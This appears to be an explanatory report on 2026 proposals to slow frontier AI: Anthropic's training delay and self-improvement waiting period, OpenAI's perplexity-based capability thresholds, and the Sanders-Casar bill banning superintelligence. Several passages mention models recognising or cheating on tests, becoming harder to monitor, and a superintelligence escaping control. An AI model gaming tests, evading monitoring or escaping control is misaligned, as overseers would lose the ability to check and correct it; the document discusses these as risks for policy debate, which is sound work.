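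Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Dario Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Infocom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will follow.

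These decisions show that a developer can still stop work after crossing a serious threshold. OpenAI had designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical weeks before it shelved the successor. The delays also produced some knowledge, since Anthropic would presumably have found fewer of those 18,000 issues if its engineers had been busy with a training run. But a company can fix every known security flaw and still not know whether its next model will have the wrong goals.

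The companies changed their plans, but none of these decisions withdrew a model that customers were already using or returned Anthropic's research to its 2024 pace. Smaller-scale work continues and will let Anthropic recover some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to a footnote to Amodei's announcement described in Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Each company also decided for itself when its pause would end. OpenAI has since reported test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving one version did not interrupt the series for long.

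### What is harder to take back

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a step that can't be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access within minutes, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, strip out the safeguards and run the model privately. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 and could not now recall the copies even if a court ordered it to. Theft has much the same effect, so Anthropic's use of the delay to protect its next model's weights matters, because a pause can protect only weights that have not yet leaked.

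A developer that pauses also loses ground to its rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely longer than six to 12 months. A six-week delay uses up about half of a three-month lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, just as Anthropic was slowing down. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If Google overtakes Anthropic during the delay, the world's most capable system will arrive only slightly later than it would have otherwise.

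The effect of revenue is less clear. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) says that favouring a pause is convenient for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, since its existing products would keep earning while its competitors stood still. A pause in training costs a market leader less than it costs a newcomer with nothing to sell, but the cost rises as customers begin to expect better models. A pause in releases, such as Anthropic's, affects sales sooner.

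Investors add to the pressure. According to Profile, Anthropic's share sale in November raised $107.3 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, a price that makes sense only if investors expect rapid growth. The shares nevertheless rose by about a tenth on the day Amodei announced the delay. They had swung sharply all week, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause.

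Competition has already led Anthropic to change a safety commitment. Until February 2026, its safety policy contained what Semafor describes as a binary trigger, which required the company to halt training of a sufficiently capable model unless it was sure the model was safe. Anthropic replaced this with more flexible responses. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

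The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes were useful only because he would later want to break free. A pledge to pause is similar, since it is valuable only if it holds when competition discourages pausing. Anthropic dropped its pledge because of that competition. It can fairly reply that a pause by one company might only hand the lead to a less careful one, and that a promise it could not keep would have misled people. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow development without help from regulators. Anthropic's six-week slowdown in November, which it made without any pledge, is a modest exception.

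### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement. The fifth element would tie further progress to better safeguards, and would allow a model's training or use to be blocked if its abilities had outpaced them.

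The newest idea is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after a company finished training a frontier model, it could not use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study the model before it is used to help build its successor. Anthropic has begun its own 14-day trial, which exempts safety research.

The delay this would produce depends on whether capabilities research stops during the wait. A company could continue the research with its previous model, which is already past its own waiting period. Suppose the newest model needs four months to build its successor, and the previous model works three-quarters as fast. During a 60-day wait, the previous model does work that would take the newest model 45 days, so the company loses only 15 days. The table shows the total for six generations.

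| Waiting period | Total delay if research stops | Total delay if the previous model carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 21 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 135 days |

Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The comparison is apt because the wait would have little effect on a slow loop and a large effect on an explosive one. If a company could otherwise produce a new model every week, a 60-day wait would at any time exclude the eight newest models from the research, and the company could not keep up that pace. A 14-day wait would exclude only the two newest.

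Olle Häggström, who thinks AI companies must stop rather than slow down, had compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revises that figure to 85 and calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that a runaway loop would need six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous level. At 14 days per generation, Anthropic's trial would then gain at most 84 days.

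Others also object to the longer period. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposals would still let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement, according to Common Dreams (2026). The same article describes an essay by Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that regulating models one at a time will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They say dangerous work would then continue "with a stamp of approval".

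Their objection is the more serious one. If testers cannot recognise an unsafe model, a longer wait will not help them determine whether a model is safe, as in the bottom row of the first table. The best reply is that people can still learn something about a model in 90 days, even if they cannot settle whether it is safe. They can watch it work on ordinary tasks, try to provoke misbehaviour and look for signs that it recognises tests. Nobody knows whether this would catch 30 per cent of dangerous models or 5 per cent, and the proposal's value depends heavily on which it is.

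Critics also doubt that Anthropic wants such a law. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of the essay but points out that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and prevented the government from blocking a dangerous model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. In the essay, Amodei takes nearly the opposite position and now wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. He has promised to make the legislation one of his priorities, so Anthropic's lobbying on the next strong bill will be a fair test of whether the company wants one.

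The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the proposals but worries that companies could satisfy them only on paper. He notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California law and another that it works from. He also questions Amodei's remaining promise to stop altogether if Anthropic no longer believed it could build AI safely. Amodei does not explain what evidence would change his mind.

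### OpenAI's limits on capability

In their post, Altman and Brockman propose limiting how capable AI becomes instead of how fast it gets there. The limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people would evolve, and a developer could pass each of a series of thresholds only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Keeping the gap small would help people notice and correct mistakes, the ability they lose at a point of no return.

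The thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A developer can calculate perplexity during pretraining, before anyone gives the model tools or a task. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time and hopes others will do the same. The test for passing the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

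Perplexity is an imperfect limit on capability because later training, better tools and better software around a model can all make it much more capable without improving its prediction of ordinary text. For example, GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model with the same perplexity. Developers would also have to agree on the test text, since a model's perplexity may differ greatly between legal documents and jokes. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, which would help, but those have the problems of cheating and test recognition described earlier.

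The post also doesn't make its limits binding, since it gives no figure for the first threshold and names no enforcer or law. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and they ask every frontier company to make the same commitment, but they do not say what OpenAI would do if one refused. In September, The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI might slow down together with other companies, and that some of those companies might not agree.

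Still, shared thresholds would solve a problem that a voluntary pause cannot. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies hold themselves to comparable standards. If all companies stopped at the same measured level, a cautious company would not fall behind its competitors.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban developing or deploying a superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need federal approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*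 (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning the government could force them to dissolve.

The main argument for a ban is that it does not require anyone to judge in time whether a particular system is safe. Its supporters also think the chance of disaster is much greater than the 10 per cent in the earlier example. At 10 per cent, going ahead is worth 8 and abandoning the system is worth 0, so a ban would be a mistake if the company had to choose between the two. But going ahead has a negative expected value once the chance exceeds one in six, and at 50 per cent it is worth −40. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Congress could also repeal a "permanent" ban if researchers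 later solved the safety problem, whereas nobody could regain control of a superintelligence that had escaped.

The bill's definition of superintelligence will cause trouble. The sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or can destroy or disempower humanity. The summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the second definition, the ban would cover AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it, and perhaps some models already in use. The department would have to supervise the destruction of any system that met the definition, so a court could have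 to decide whether a popular commercial product must be destroyed.

The bill also faces a hostile president. The day before the sponsors unveiled it, Donald Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If Congress passed the bill, he could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. His term runs until January 2029, but the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, the ban would probably come too late to prevent the recursive self-improvement that Casar says it targets.

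### Who would hold the switch

All the proposals that rely on a government give officials a great deal of power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he also expects that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow will protect those companies from newcomers. His first objection applies even more strongly to a single department that could approve models, destroy them and put companies out of business. A president who controlled that department could use it against a company that had criticised him.

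Amodei's plan spreads the power more widely. States could pass stricter laws, people harmed by AI could still sue, and non-government evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. This makes it harder for one captured regulator to approve a dangerous model. It offers less protection against a regulator that blocks a safe model out of spite, because neither a state nor an evaluator could overrule a federal refusal. Leaving the decision to the companies is also risky, because they profit from going ahead and bear only part of the harm if they are wrong.

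### Slowing down with China in the race

Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Trump uses the same fear to argue for lighter rules. The effect of Amodei's own rule depends on what happens during the waiting periods in the second table. If research stopped during each wait, six generations would lose 12 to 18 months, at least as long as the six-to-12-month lead that Amodei attributes to American companies. If the previous models continued the research, the loss would be three to four and a half months, and the companies would stay ahead. But this milder version would gain much less time than the "extra year or two" for alignment research that Amodei hoped slowing down might provide in his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

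Amodei would make up the difference by slowing China too. He wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and he wants to end remote access from China to data centres. He also wants stronger protection against the theft of model weights and against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Both matter because a country that copies the leader slows down when the leader does. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, particularly if China had to advance the frontier by itself. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

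Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls. In June, Anthropic itself proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, the company said such a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down.

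Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Inspectors could check a pause in very large training runs in a similar way, because such runs need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. A waiting period would be much harder to verify, since inspectors would have to know what a model was doing as well as whether the machines were on. Embedded evaluators might be able to check this at Anthropic, but China would have to admit them too. Even a treaty that both sides can verify may not last. The United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.
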